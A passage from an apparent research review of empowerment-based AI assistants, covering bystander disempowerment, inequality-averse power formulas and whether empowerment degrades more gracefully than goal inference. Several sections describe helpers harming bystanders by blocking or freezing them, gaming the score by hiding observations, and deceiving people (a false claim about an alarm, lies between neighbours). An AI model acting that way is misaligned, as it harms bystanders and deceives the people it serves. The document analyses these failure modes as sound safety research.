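The lobby example involved only one person. When several people share a building, the designer also has to decide whose actions go into the empowerment formula and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The helper needs both answers even if it never forms a belief about anybody's goals.

Suppose a helper works for one of two flatmates and has no information about what either wants. Each flatmate has 2 bits of empowerment. If the helper stacks boxes in the hallway, its user will have 4 bits and the other flatmate 1. A helper that maximizes only its user's bits will stack the boxes. So will one that maximizes the total, which rises from 4 to 5. One that maximizes the bits of whoever has least will leave the hallway clear, because stacking the boxes would lower that minimum from 2 to 1.

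### A loss compared with what?

Yang and colleagues studied helpers that count only their user. Anyone else whom the helper affects is a bystander. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, discounted and added up over an episode in which the helper follows policy $\pi$. The bystander disempowerment that a trained helper $\pi_A$ causes, relative to a reference helper in the same surroundings, is

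$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

The trained helper disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. The measure depends on what the bystander's own actions bring about. If a helper carried a bystander to all their usual places regardless of what the bystander did, the bystander would count as disempowered, even though they could still reach those places.

The measured effect on a bystander depends on the baseline, which in the experiments is a helper that acts at random. Suppose a bystander's options over an episode measure 10 bits with no helper, 8 with a random helper and 9 with the trained one. The trained helper adds a bit compared with the random helper but removes one compared with no helper. To choose a baseline, the designer must decide how much freedom a bystander can reasonably expect.

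Theorem 4.3 in the same paper gives a condition for disempowerment. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the reference helper, it raises the user's empowerment from then on and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Roughly, the bystander ends up worse off if the trained helper makes trade-offs so often that the bystander's total losses from them exceed its gains elsewhere.

This is a plausible account of the mechanism, but the theorem as stated can count the same loss several times, because a loss "from then on" already includes every later step. Suppose the reference helper leaves the bystander in a cupboard with 1 bit per step. After one step, the trained helper lets them into a workshop but obstructs them there, which benefits the user and leaves the bystander with 2 bits per step instead of 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss from the obstruction is 10 bits counted from any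 given step on. Summing these losses over the discounted stay gives 90 bits, against a gain of 9 from entering the workshop. The theorem's condition holds, yet the bystander has 19 bits in total with the trained helper and 10 with the reference. Counting only each action's own effect, while holding later behaviour fixed, would avoid the double counting.

### The box in the hallway

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and a helper. The user and bystander walk to their goals, and in most versions a new goal appears whenever someone reaches one. Their rewards are independent, so the bystander's success doesn't reduce the user's reward. Some helpers have a body and can move only adjacent boxes, while others have no body and can move any box. Some of the helpers without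 a body can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

In one grid, the user starts behind boxes in a corner. The helper pushes a box to the right, blocking the hallway the bystander needs. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The helper could pull the box back later but never does, because doing so wouldn't serve its objective. In the 2025 version of the paper, Yang and colleagues tried 110 arrangements of keys and goals in this grid, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway.

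For the 2026 revision they generated grids automatically and measured how often the helper disempowered the bystander.

| What the helper can do | Goal inference | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Move adjacent boxes | 61% | 56% |
| Move any box | 58% | 31% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 96% | 27% |

According to the appendix, a helper trained to get the user to their goal can see that goal, so the middle column seems to describe perfect goal inference. The 96 per cent is probably so high because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way. Helpers trained on empowerment can also learn to freeze the bystander, and one in a hand-built grid did so more and more often as training went on. Even so, the right-hand column shows less disempowerment where helpers had more abilities.

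These percentages are useful for comparing helpers, but they don't estimate how often bystanders would lose out in real buildings. The program that generates the grids surrounds the user with boxes and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user needs help from the start and the bystander starts with a clear route that can be lost. The definition also counts any loss, however small.

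Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by simulating many short futures for each move a person could make, with everyone moving at random after that first move. They then calculate how much the first move reveals about the person's position three steps later. The formal definition instead uses everyone's actual behaviour, including the trained helper's. Because the simulated moves are random, the estimate can reflect a box that already blocks the hallway, but not the helper's tendency to put one there next.

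A longer look-ahead shrinks the difference in these scores between someone who can move freely and someone who can't. On an open grid where a person can stay put or step in any of four directions, their first move is worth 2.32 bits one step ahead, 0.71 bits three steps ahead and about 0.15 bits ten steps ahead, because the later random moves obscure its effect. Someone walled into a single cell scores 0 in every case.

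The number of simulated futures probably matters less. With 100 simulated futures per move, chance variation would inflate the three-step score on the open grid by about 0.05 bits and leave the captive's score at 0. Yang and colleagues don't report testing how their percentages change with either setting, so small differences between percentages deserve little weight.

### Counting the bystander as well

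The simplest remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 arrangements where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. Where it rose, it ended about 2 per cent above its level with a random helper. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, and the user significantly less. Yang and colleagues say that whether this is a good trade-off depends on whose interests the helper should serve.

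They credit the method to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that paper's joint empowerment is a different quantity. It measures the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state, treating the group as one organism. Van der Heiden and colleagues used it as an extra reward for training artificial agents to cooperate, not for dividing help among people.

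Suppose a lamp lights only when exactly one of two switches is up, and two people each set one switch at random. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp lights, so the sum of the two people's individual scores is 0 bits. Together they can decide whether it lights, so their joint capacity is 1 bit. If each switch instead has its own lamp, both measures give 2 bits whether each person has one switch or one person has both, so a designer who cares how power is distributed needs another formula.

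### Protecting whoever has least

Heitzig and Potham derive one from axioms about how the power of a whole group, $P$, should depend on each person's individual power, $I_h$. Three of them deal directly with comparisons between people:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which amount of power.
- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, provided that the first doesn't end up below the second.
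- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

They also require that more power for anyone is better, that people whose power stays the same don't affect a comparison, and that adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing. Slowing down everyone's progress towards their goals equally must leave the ranking unchanged. Together with a condition on how one person's power adds up across unrelated situations, the axioms force the formula

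$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $\xi$ is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality.

The derivation first shows that the ranking must come from adding up some function of each person's power. Slowing everyone down equally subtracts the same number of bits from each person, and only a linear or exponential function ranks groups the same way before and after that shift. Limited trade-off then requires the function to have an upper bound, which leaves $-2^{-\xi I_h}$.

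The axiom about unlimited power already requires that ceiling, because without one a newcomer with unlimited power would outweigh everyone else. A designer who finds the formula too egalitarian can't avoid it just by dropping inequality aversion and limited trade-off.

For the two flatmates, the helper's decision depends on $\xi$. With $\xi = 0.5$, stacking the boxes raises $P$ from 0 to 0.06, so the helper stacks them. With $\xi = 1$, stacking them lowers $P$ from 1 to 0.83, so the helper leaves the hallway clear.

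Heitzig and Potham's Corollary 4.1 shows that if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$, no gain to $k$ other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0. With $\xi = 2$, this holds for up to three others. Before the change, the four people contribute $4 \times 2^{-2} = 1$ to the sum. Afterwards, the person with no choice left contributes 1 on their own, and the others still add something however powerful they become, so the sum grows and $P$ falls.

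The protection is much weaker with four others, because the helper will take the person's last bit if doing so leaves each of the four with more than 2 bits. Protecting one person against any gain to 1,000 others would require a $\xi$ of about 10.

Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. That defence would fit a rule that protected only a person's last choice, but the corollary holds at every level of power, because subtracting the same number of bits from everyone doesn't change the ranking. With $\xi = 2$, no gain to three people who have 20 bits each can make up for taking a fourth from 20 bits to 19. That loss leaves the fourth person with about half a million options instead of a million, which hardly violates a minimal right.

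Their 2025 paper set $\xi$ to 1, which protects a person's bit against any gain to one equally powerful person. For people with many options, the paper treats taking one of someone's $k$ options as acceptable if another person with $k$ options gains at least two, or if someone with $2k$ options gains at least five.

Under anonymity, an assistant's owner counts for no more than a passer-by, which is a practical drawback for anyone who buys one. An assistant that was only forbidden to reduce the group's overall long-term power could favour its owner, but a bystander could then lose power if other people gained enough.

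### Six numbers to argue about

Heitzig and Potham list six normative parameters in the full design, which also combines power over time and across uncertain futures.

| Parameter | What it decides |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | How much less a goal counts if it takes longer to reach |
| $\gamma_r$ | How much people's later power counts against their present power |
| $\zeta$ | How strongly a few reliable goals outweigh many unreliable ones |
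| $\xi$ | How strongly to protect the least powerful people |
| $\eta$ | How much to favour steady power over power that rises and falls |
| $\rho$ | How strongly to avoid uncertainty about future power |

This list can be read as bringing values back in a different form. Choosing each number means answering a question about fairness, patience or risk on which reasonable people disagree.

A more favourable reading is that six published numbers are easier to debate than a reward function inside a neural network. Someone who learns what $\xi = 2$ means for three neighbours can object that three is too many or too few. People can also test a learned reward function on such cases, but if they dislike its answer, they may find no single setting to change.

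The favourable reading is persuasive about $\xi$ itself, but the effect of $\xi$ depends on how the designer measures each person's power. If the designer lists each of one flatmate's goals in four variants, that flatmate's computed power rises by 2 bits although nothing in their life has changed. With $\xi = 2$, the helper then gives small changes in their power a sixteenth of the previous weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, note that an objective based on attaining goals can be gamed through the choice of its goal list. They do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

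The six parameters also leave out some decisions about fairness. Suppose two flatmates share a car, and whoever has it has more power. They could take turns having it for a year, or one of them could keep it for good. The formula combines people's power at each moment before it combines moments, so it rates the two arrangements equally. An alternative in the paper's appendix first works out each person's power over a lifetime, then combines people. With $\xi$ above 1 and $\rho = 1$, it favours taking turns. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine people's power first mostly for pragmatic reasons, such as making the helper easier to train.

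Their 2025 experiment could not test these choices, because its grid contained only one person. Larger groups also raise the question of who belongs in the sum. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed set of people and expect problems from population ethics in "very large contexts". But if the set can grow, every newcomer with finite power adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers $P$. With $\xi = 1$, two parents with 2 bits of power each have a $P$ of 1, which falls to −0.58 when they have a baby who starts with 0 bits. A helper that maximised $P$ would count the birth as a loss even if the parents kept all their options.

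## Does this kind of help fail more gently than guessing goals?

The designer of a goal-agnostic helper has to choose a human model, a state representation, a horizon and the people who count, and any of these choices can be wrong. Defenders of the approach accept this, but their main argument is that such errors harm the person less than an error about their goal would. A helper that is confident in the wrong goal works against the person, while one that uses a rough measure of the person's options may only leave them with fewer options than it could have.

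Du and colleagues recommend their method where inferring the goal is too difficult or acting on a wrong one is too risky. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to catastrophic outcomes. Heitzig and Potham add that people's goals change and that nobody can predict them with certainty. These are good reasons to expect goal inference to go wrong, but they don't show that empowerment would go wrong less badly, which the defence also requires.

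### What gentle failure would look like

Graceful degradation means performance that falls slowly, without collapsing, as a system's assumptions become more wrong. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the average benefit to the person when one of the helper's assumptions is wrong by an amount $\varepsilon$. The loss is

$$L(\varepsilon) = V(0) - V(\varepsilon),$$

and the helper degrades gracefully if $L$ rises slowly and without sudden jumps. A robot that never moves passes this test perfectly, since it is equally useless at every $\varepsilon$. The height of the curve therefore matters as well as its slope.

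Good evidence would be two curves showing how each kind of helper's performance changes as errors grow, with the same tasks and the same errors for both. Comparing goal inference that has a wrong list of goals with empowerment that has no errors is much weaker evidence, because it shows only how much performance the first helper loses and how well the second performs when nothing is wrong.

### Four blocks in the middle of a grid

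Du and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. A simulated person heads straight for a goal cell in a small grid, but heavy blocks are in the way. The helper can push a block into any free neighbouring cell, and it sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one scenario, the person starts in the centre with blocks on all four sides. In the other, two blocks trap the person in a corner. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial counted as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

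The goal-inference helper updated its beliefs after each of the person's moves. It considered either two candidate goals or every cell in the grid. In some of the two-candidate trials, neither candidate was the true goal. The step counts below are averages over successful trials only.

| Helper | Centre: success | Centre: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, true goal is one of two | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
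| Goal inference, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Empowerment, variance | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |

Empowerment is slower and more reliable, so the better choice depends on how often the list of goals is right. Suppose that success is worth 1 and each step costs 0.05, and ignore the time lost in failed trials. If the true goal is on the two-item list with probability $q$, goal inference wins in the centre when

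$$q\,(1 - 0.05 \times 2.57) + (1-q) \times 0.55\,(1 - 0.05 \times 3.30) > 1 - 0.05 \times 4.80,$$

which means that $q$ has to exceed about 73 per cent. In the corner the threshold is only about 36 per cent, because a wrong list does little harm there.

The threshold is sensitive to the penalty for each step. At 0.01 per step it rises to 95 per cent in the centre, and at 0.1 it falls to 40 per cent. Failures also take time, so if the penalty is 0.05 per step and the person gives up after 20 steps, goal inference needs the right list 87 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore clearly favours empowerment when the person is in no hurry and the helper's list is doubtful.

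### Why goal inference failed there

Every failure happened because the helper, mistaken or unsure about the goal, pushed a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited beside it. Since the person made no further moves, the helper learned nothing more and left the block where it was.

A better human model would break this deadlock, at least when the true goal is on the list, because waiting beside a block is evidence about what lies underneath. Suppose a grid has 25 cells and the helper gives each the same probability, so it starts with a 4 per cent belief that the goal is under a particular block. Someone whose goal is there will wait at every step, while someone with another goal might stand still one step in ten. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to 29 per cent after one step of waiting, 81 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. A helper with this model would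 soon move the block. The result therefore depends a good deal on how exactly the goal-inference helper updated its beliefs, which one of the reviewers of Du and colleagues' paper asked about.

The condition in which every cell was a candidate goal supports this reading. The true goal was always on the list, yet the success rate in the centre was 50 per cent, no better than when the goal was missing. A missing goal therefore can't explain those failures. The most likely causes are how the helper acted while unsure and its failure to learn from a person who stood still.

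The test also suited empowerment unusually well. The helper correctly assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell. The researchers drew the goals at random, which suits a helper that gives every outcome equal weight. Another reviewer observed that in both of the paper's test worlds, the grid and the Lunar Lander game, being able to reach more states leads directly to reaching the goal more often, and asked about worlds with hazards. A stairgate, for example, reduces the number of places a toddler can reach, so a helper that counted places would open it.

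In this experiment, the goal-inference helper had errors in its assumptions and the state-counting helper had essentially none. The state-counting helper doesn't use a list of goals, so a worse list doesn't lower its success rate. That is an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when that helper's own assumptions are wrong.

The results for the variance-based helper come closest to answering this question, because variance is a poor substitute for empowerment. This helper took 1.9 more steps than the counting helper in the centre and 3.6 more in the corner, and it failed only once in 200 trials. On this evidence, using a crude measure of empowerment slows the helper somewhat but barely reduces its success rate.

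### More blocks, and three kitchens

That result did not hold on harder tasks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeats the grid experiment with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the variance-based helper learned faster than ESR, the algorithm that learns effective empowerment from the person's behaviour, and ended up about as good. With five or more, the variance-based helper did worse than one that moved at random. Du and colleagues' goal-inference helper also failed on every grid but the easiest, even though it had a model of how the world works.

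The second set of tests used the cooking game Overcooked, where the helper sees the kitchen as an image. The cook was a program that imitated recorded human play. The reward-inference helper in these tests estimated the value of each action from behaviour, then derived a reward function from those estimates.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Variance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
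| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR did best in every kitchen. In Coordination Ring it learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead is attractive in an assistant, but finishing the fuller pot might have produced a meal sooner.

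The table is weak evidence against goal inference in general. Reward inference scored far below random action in Cramped Room and about the same as random in the other two kitchens, so it is a poor representative of goal-inference methods. Its low scores are also hard to blame on an incomplete list of goals, because everyone in the game is trying to make meals.

The widest gap in Cramped Room is between the two empowerment methods, at 86 points, compared with 52 between ESR and reward inference. Both empowerment methods leave out the person's goal, so an error about goals can't explain why one scored 91 and the other 5. The more likely cause is estimation error, where the number the helper maximises stops tracking the person's influence, although ESR's longer look-ahead and different human model may also have contributed. Dropping goal inference removes errors about goals but not estimation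 errors.

### A jump from full success to none

Some failures of empowerment come from measuring the right quantity perfectly, but over the wrong list of features. In the switchboard example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a helper gives the person either working controls for four goals or a board of switches that nobody cares about. We can turn this example into a loss curve by treating the number of useless switches as the size of the error. Over three steps, the working controls allow 13 different histories, and a board with $m$ switches allows $(m+1)^3$.

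With one switch, the board allows 8 histories, so the helper chooses the working controls and the person can reach every goal. Adding a second switch raises the board's count to 27, so the helper chooses the board instead, and the share of goals the person can reach drops abruptly from 100 per cent to zero. The example is artificial, but real rooms contain many things that people can alter but don't care about.

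Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider controls wired to the wrong outcomes. In a case with two goals, the person gets the one they pursue 90 per cent of the time when the wiring is correct and never when it is swapped, yet an observer could learn just as much from the results about which goal they were pursuing. The researchers credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) with the related point that shuffling the keys on an assistive device does not change the mutual information between the user's command and the next state. A score based on that quantity would therefore not detect that the device had become unusable. People do eventually learn an odd layout, so this total failure may be temporary.

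### Noticing that no goal fits

Goal inference has improved since the grid experiment, and much of the work concerns the failure that Du and colleagues exposed. Bayes' rule makes this failure worse than it needs to be because it compares the listed goals only with each other. Suppose the list has two goals, and the person's movements have a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. Both goals explain the movements very poorly, but the helper ends up 99.9 per cent sure of the first.

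The remedy is to ask how well the best goal explains the behaviour in absolute terms. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) did this for robots that learn objectives from demonstrations and from people pushing the arm. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, extended the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with the robot's help. For each known task, the robot estimates

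$$\hat\beta = \frac{t\,k}{2\,(\lambda + \text{excess cost})},$$

where $t$ is the number of time steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The excess cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path for that task. The person's share of control is 1 or $1/\hat\beta$, whichever is smaller, with $\hat\beta$ taken from the most likely task.

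For example, with 10 steps in three dimensions and $\lambda = 1$, an excess cost of 4 gives $\hat\beta = 3$, and the robot supplies two thirds of the motion. An excess cost of 29 gives $\hat\beta = 0.5$, and the person has full control.

Eleven people tried this on a simulated arm. When the robot knew the goal, its help was about as good as the standard method of blending human and robot control, and better than no help. When the goal or skill was new to the robot, participants pressed fewer keys and strayed less from the intended path than with standard blending, and did about as well as with no help. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help with it too, which saved participants effort.

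This limits the loss, since a wrong list deprives the person of the robot's help and little else. But how well the person then fares depends on what they can do alone. Someone shut in by heavy blocks gains nothing when the robot steps back, so in that case it would make more sense for the robot to switch to raising the person's empowerment. Zurek and colleagues also acknowledge that a very clumsy user pursuing a known goal can look like someone with a new one. The robot might then withdraw its help from the people who most need it.

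Other researchers have tried to stop the list of goals from running out. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes new goals and discards old ones after each round of conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines conversation with the person's actions, which worked significantly better than the dialogue method when the list of goals was open.

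The robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* also gets its goals from a language model, which keeps proposing them as the scene changes. The robot stops collecting proposals when its estimated coverage reaches 95 per cent. If $f_1$ goals have come up only once in $n$ proposals, the estimate is $1 - f_1/n$, so 40 proposals would be enough if two goals had come up only once. The estimate measures how well the robot has sampled the goals the model would propose, so it can't reveal a goal the model would never propose.

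The robot therefore has two further safeguards. It returns full control if the person's joystick movements point away from what every listed goal would require, and even when it is confident it contributes only a tenth of the motion, which is partly why its mistakes do little harm. In a study with 12 participants, people completed tasks about as often and as quickly as when they steered unaided, but spent less time at the controls, and 11 of them preferred it to the three alternatives. For tasks that were new to the robot, participants had to do everything themselves on the first attempt, and the success rate reached 100 per cent by the third.

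### Assistance with $10^{400}$ possible goals

Du and colleagues' goal-inference helper failed more often when every cell was a candidate goal than when it had a correct list of two. Critics of assistance games have long doubted that they could work outside toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) answered much of that doubt with a building task in Minecraft, in which the person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. The task has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

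The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches ahead through possible actions. With a simulated builder, it placed about 26 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen people then built houses with several assistants and rated their helpfulness on a five-point scale. This assistant scored 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper.

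Laidlaw and colleagues also came closest to testing how goal inference degrades when the assistant's model of the human is wrong. They built eight models of human behaviour, trained an assistant with each, and tried every assistant with every model. In most pairings, the builder finished at least as much of the house with fewer actions, even though the assistant had trained with a different model. The worst assistants came from the two models that treated people as rational or nearly rational. Those two models were also by far the worst at predicting real players, finishing about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes when real people finished 42 per cent.

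So a moderately wrong human model did limited damage here and a very wrong one did more, roughly as graceful degradation requires. This is partly because of the task, in which a misplaced block loses one point and anyone can remove it. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. In Du and colleagues' grid, by contrast, one misplaced block could end the person's chances. How gently a helper fails may depend more on whether people can undo its mistakes than on whether it infers goals. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant never faced a player who wanted something other than a house.

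### The same mistake in both helpers

Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an empowerment helper, and Du and colleagues did not test their empowerment helper with a wrong human model. The missing experiment would give goal-guessing and empowerment helpers the same error and increase it step by step. This is feasible because both need a human model, a state representation and a horizon. A researcher could overstate what the person can do, delete a feature from the state, or shorten the horizon by the same amount for each helper, and plot the results together. The plot should also show effects on bystanders, because a helper can harm them while serving its user well.

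Evidence on how far ahead the helper looks suggests that empowerment would not always fail more gradually than guessing goals. In the hallway test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the helper kept clear of the person with a longer look-ahead but blocked the way in all ten runs with a shorter one.

Errors in the implicit prior can also cause many failures. In the earlier example with ten outcomes, the counting helper's success rate falls gradually from 80 to 10 per cent as more people want something from the smaller option, because the helper fails each of them.

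An example shows why the height of the curves matters in this comparison. The error is a misspecified choice set, meaning the helper is wrong about which options the person has. Suppose a kitchen has two cupboards and the helper has time to open only one. The first holds four things, but its door is too stiff for the person to open. The second holds three things and is locked. The person is equally likely to want any of the seven.

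| Helper | Knows the door is too stiff | Thinks the person can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 100% | 43% |
| Counting options | 57% | 43% |

A goal-inference helper with the right model sees which cupboard the person walks to and opens it. With the wrong model, it leaves people to open the first cupboard themselves, so it helps only those who want something from the second. The counting helper should open the first cupboard, which holds more. With the wrong model, it counts the four things in the first cupboard as already within reach and opens the second.

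The same mistake lowers the goal-inference helper's performance by 57 percentage points and the counting helper's by 14, so counting does fail more gently, with a drop about a quarter as large. But the person is no better off with the counting helper when the assumption is wrong, and much worse off when it is right. The defence would succeed only if goal inference did worse than empowerment after both had made the same mistake.

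## Does the gentleness last when the helper is very capable?

The helpers in the experiments so far could do little more than push boxes, place blocks or steady a lander. A more capable helper has more ways to raise its score, some of which may not help the person. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count by flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Defenders of empowerment think it is an exception.

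### Helpers with more abilities

Yang and colleagues found some encouraging evidence. In the rates given earlier, helpers that maximised their user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often as they gained abilities. A still weaker helper, which could push adjacent boxes but not pull them, did so 43 per cent of the time. Only the drop from 56 to 31 per cent, when the helper became able to move any box, is too large to be chance, but harm didn't rise steadily with ability. The choice of objective also mattered more for the stronger helpers. In the two weaker groups, goal inference and empowerment led to similar rates of disempowerment.

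Yang and colleagues suggest that a helper that can move any box has more ways to help its user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way. The push-only helper sometimes pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues also think the strongest helper's calculation gave little value to freezing the bystander because it assumed that the bystander moved at random. This explanation is less reassuring, because freezing might be useful to a helper whose calculation included where the bystander was heading.

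In this experiment, a more capable helper is one with more possible actions. The helpers all looked three steps ahead in a grid of 25 cells, which gave them few ways to score well without helping. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a helper would behave if it searched much harder for a high score.

### Cannell's convergence argument

The main argument that empowerment would survive such a search comes from Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. People with very different long-term goals mostly need the same things first, such as health, money, knowledge and influence. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. If it holds, a helper that maximises someone's power will do nearly what it would have done if it had known their long-term values. Cannell writes this as

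$$\lim_{\beta \to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $P$ is the person's power, $V$ is how much they value that state, $\beta$ is a discount factor, and $f$ turns an objective into a plan. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the two plans become the same.

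The argument also has an answer to changing values. Any error in a learned model of someone's values grows as those values drift, whereas power stays useful whatever they come to want. This is its most persuasive part, at least over long periods. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. Nearly every long-term goal calls for power first.
2. The person cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.
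3. The quantity that the helper computes tracks real power.
4. The helper can recognise the same person in the future.

Some goals don't call for power. Cannell accepts that the convergence fails for someone who wants to die, but argues that a well-aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway. In Cannell's example, a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour that makes a contented person suicidal, and the person would earlier have wanted someone to prevent this. The argument works well for this case but less well for a considered request for euthanasia, which, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, is legal in several countries.

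Extreme patience brings back the problem of saving and never spending. Suppose savings grow by 5 per cent a year, and spending twice as much is worth twice as much to the person. Waiting another year multiplies the value of spending by $1.05\beta$, so if $\beta$ is above about 0.952, waiting is always better. The plan for maximum power is then the same as the plan for maximum value, and the person never spends anything. Real people avoid this because they die and because each extra pound matters less to the rich. Cannell recognises that mortality limits patience, and expects people to become more patient once their minds run on computers. The convergence is therefore most plausible for people quite unlike anyone now alive.

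The reply to Goodhart's law depends on the third premise. Cannell describes empowerment as the proxy that the plans of almost all reasonable utility functions converge to, so optimising it harder should bring the plans closer together. This may be true of an ideal quantity defined by that convergence, but a helper has to maximise a formula, such as channel capacity or effective empowerment. Cannell admits that bad approximations could break the convergence, but thinks designers are unlikely to use them because they would hamper a selfish AI just as much as a helpful one.

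Progress in building capable AI gives designers less reason to correct an AI's misjudgment of other people's power than Cannell supposes. An AI that misjudges its own power will fail at its tasks, and its builders will notice, but it can misjudge somebody else's power and remain competent while harming that person.

The helper needs to recognise the same person because it could otherwise raise the score by replacing them with someone more powerful. Cannell says any realistic version would have to preserve the person's identity, and that this is a real problem to solve. Charlie Steiner objected that a maximiser would treat identity as a constraint and change everything about the person that the test for "still the same person" allowed. Someone would have to decide which traits that test protects.

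### High scores without control

Cannell describes how a person can have a high empowerment score but little real control. If empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what they later perceive, a computer command that repeats whatever they type gives a nearly perfect score. A mirror in a physical room does much the same. Cannell's solution is to measure the effect on the state of the world instead, because a mirror changes only a small part of it.

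The size of the changed part doesn't matter to the formula, though. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the actions themselves, so over $n$ steps with $|A|$ possible actions at each step,

$$I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n) \le n \log_2 |A|.$$

With 32 possible actions at each of 20 steps, a person's empowerment can be at most 100 bits. A device that keeps a lasting record of every action reaches this maximum, because the final state then reveals exactly what the person did. After that, unlocking a door or curing an illness doesn't increase the helper's reward unless it gives the person new actions. A designer can leave such records out of the state representation, but only if they anticipate them.

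A commenter on Cannell's essay proposed a worse device, a box that encrypts the person's actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. To see how the measures differ, suppose a small version has a keypad that accepts 1,024 codes. Each code brings about a different future, and the person can't tell which code does what. A panel of 8 labelled buttons would let them choose among 8 futures.

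| Measure | Keypad | Labelled buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| Effective empowerment, if the person varies their choices evenly | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| Goal-conditioned power, with a correct human model | −10 bits | 3 bits |
| Goal-conditioned power, if the helper thinks the person knows the codes | 10 bits | 3 bits |

Restricting the count to states the person could realistically reach doesn't help, because anyone can type any of the codes. Heitzig and Potham's goal-conditioned measure gives the right answer because the person would get the future they wanted only once in 1,024 attempts. That protection depends entirely on the model of the human, and an error in that model changes the keypad's score by 20 bits.

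A helper could also tamper with what it observes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of this without explaining how it would work. The helper could raise the score by hiding what came before the person's action, but not by hiding the outcome, since a blurrier outcome can't reveal more about the action. The person who strictly alternates between coffee and hot chocolate scores 0 bits when the helper remembers yesterday's drink and looks one step ahead. If the helper turns its camera away from yesterday's cup, today's choice looks random and the score rises to 1 bit. The designer can prevent this by computing the score from sensors that the helper doesn't control.

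If a helper is scored on what people think they can do, it can score well by giving them false beliefs. For example, it could tell a resident that a disconnected alarm will call a nurse, and the resident would believe they had an option that doesn't exist. They would soon discover a lie about a light switch, but perhaps not one about an alarm they never press. Scoring the helper on actual results removes this incentive, because a resident who relies on the alarm will fail to reach a nurse.

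False beliefs about other people, however, can improve actual results. Heitzig and Potham predict that their helper might mislead people about each other's behaviour when the truth would leave everyone worse off. Suppose two neighbours share a footbridge that lasts only if both maintain it. Each will do their part only if they believe the other would otherwise block the path, though neither would. With the bridge they have 3 bits of power each, and without it 1 bit each. With inequality aversion $\xi = 1$, the lie raises the group's power from 0 to 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and how others actually behave, but leave open whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it raises total power. The neighbours might well object to being deceived, even if it gives them more power.

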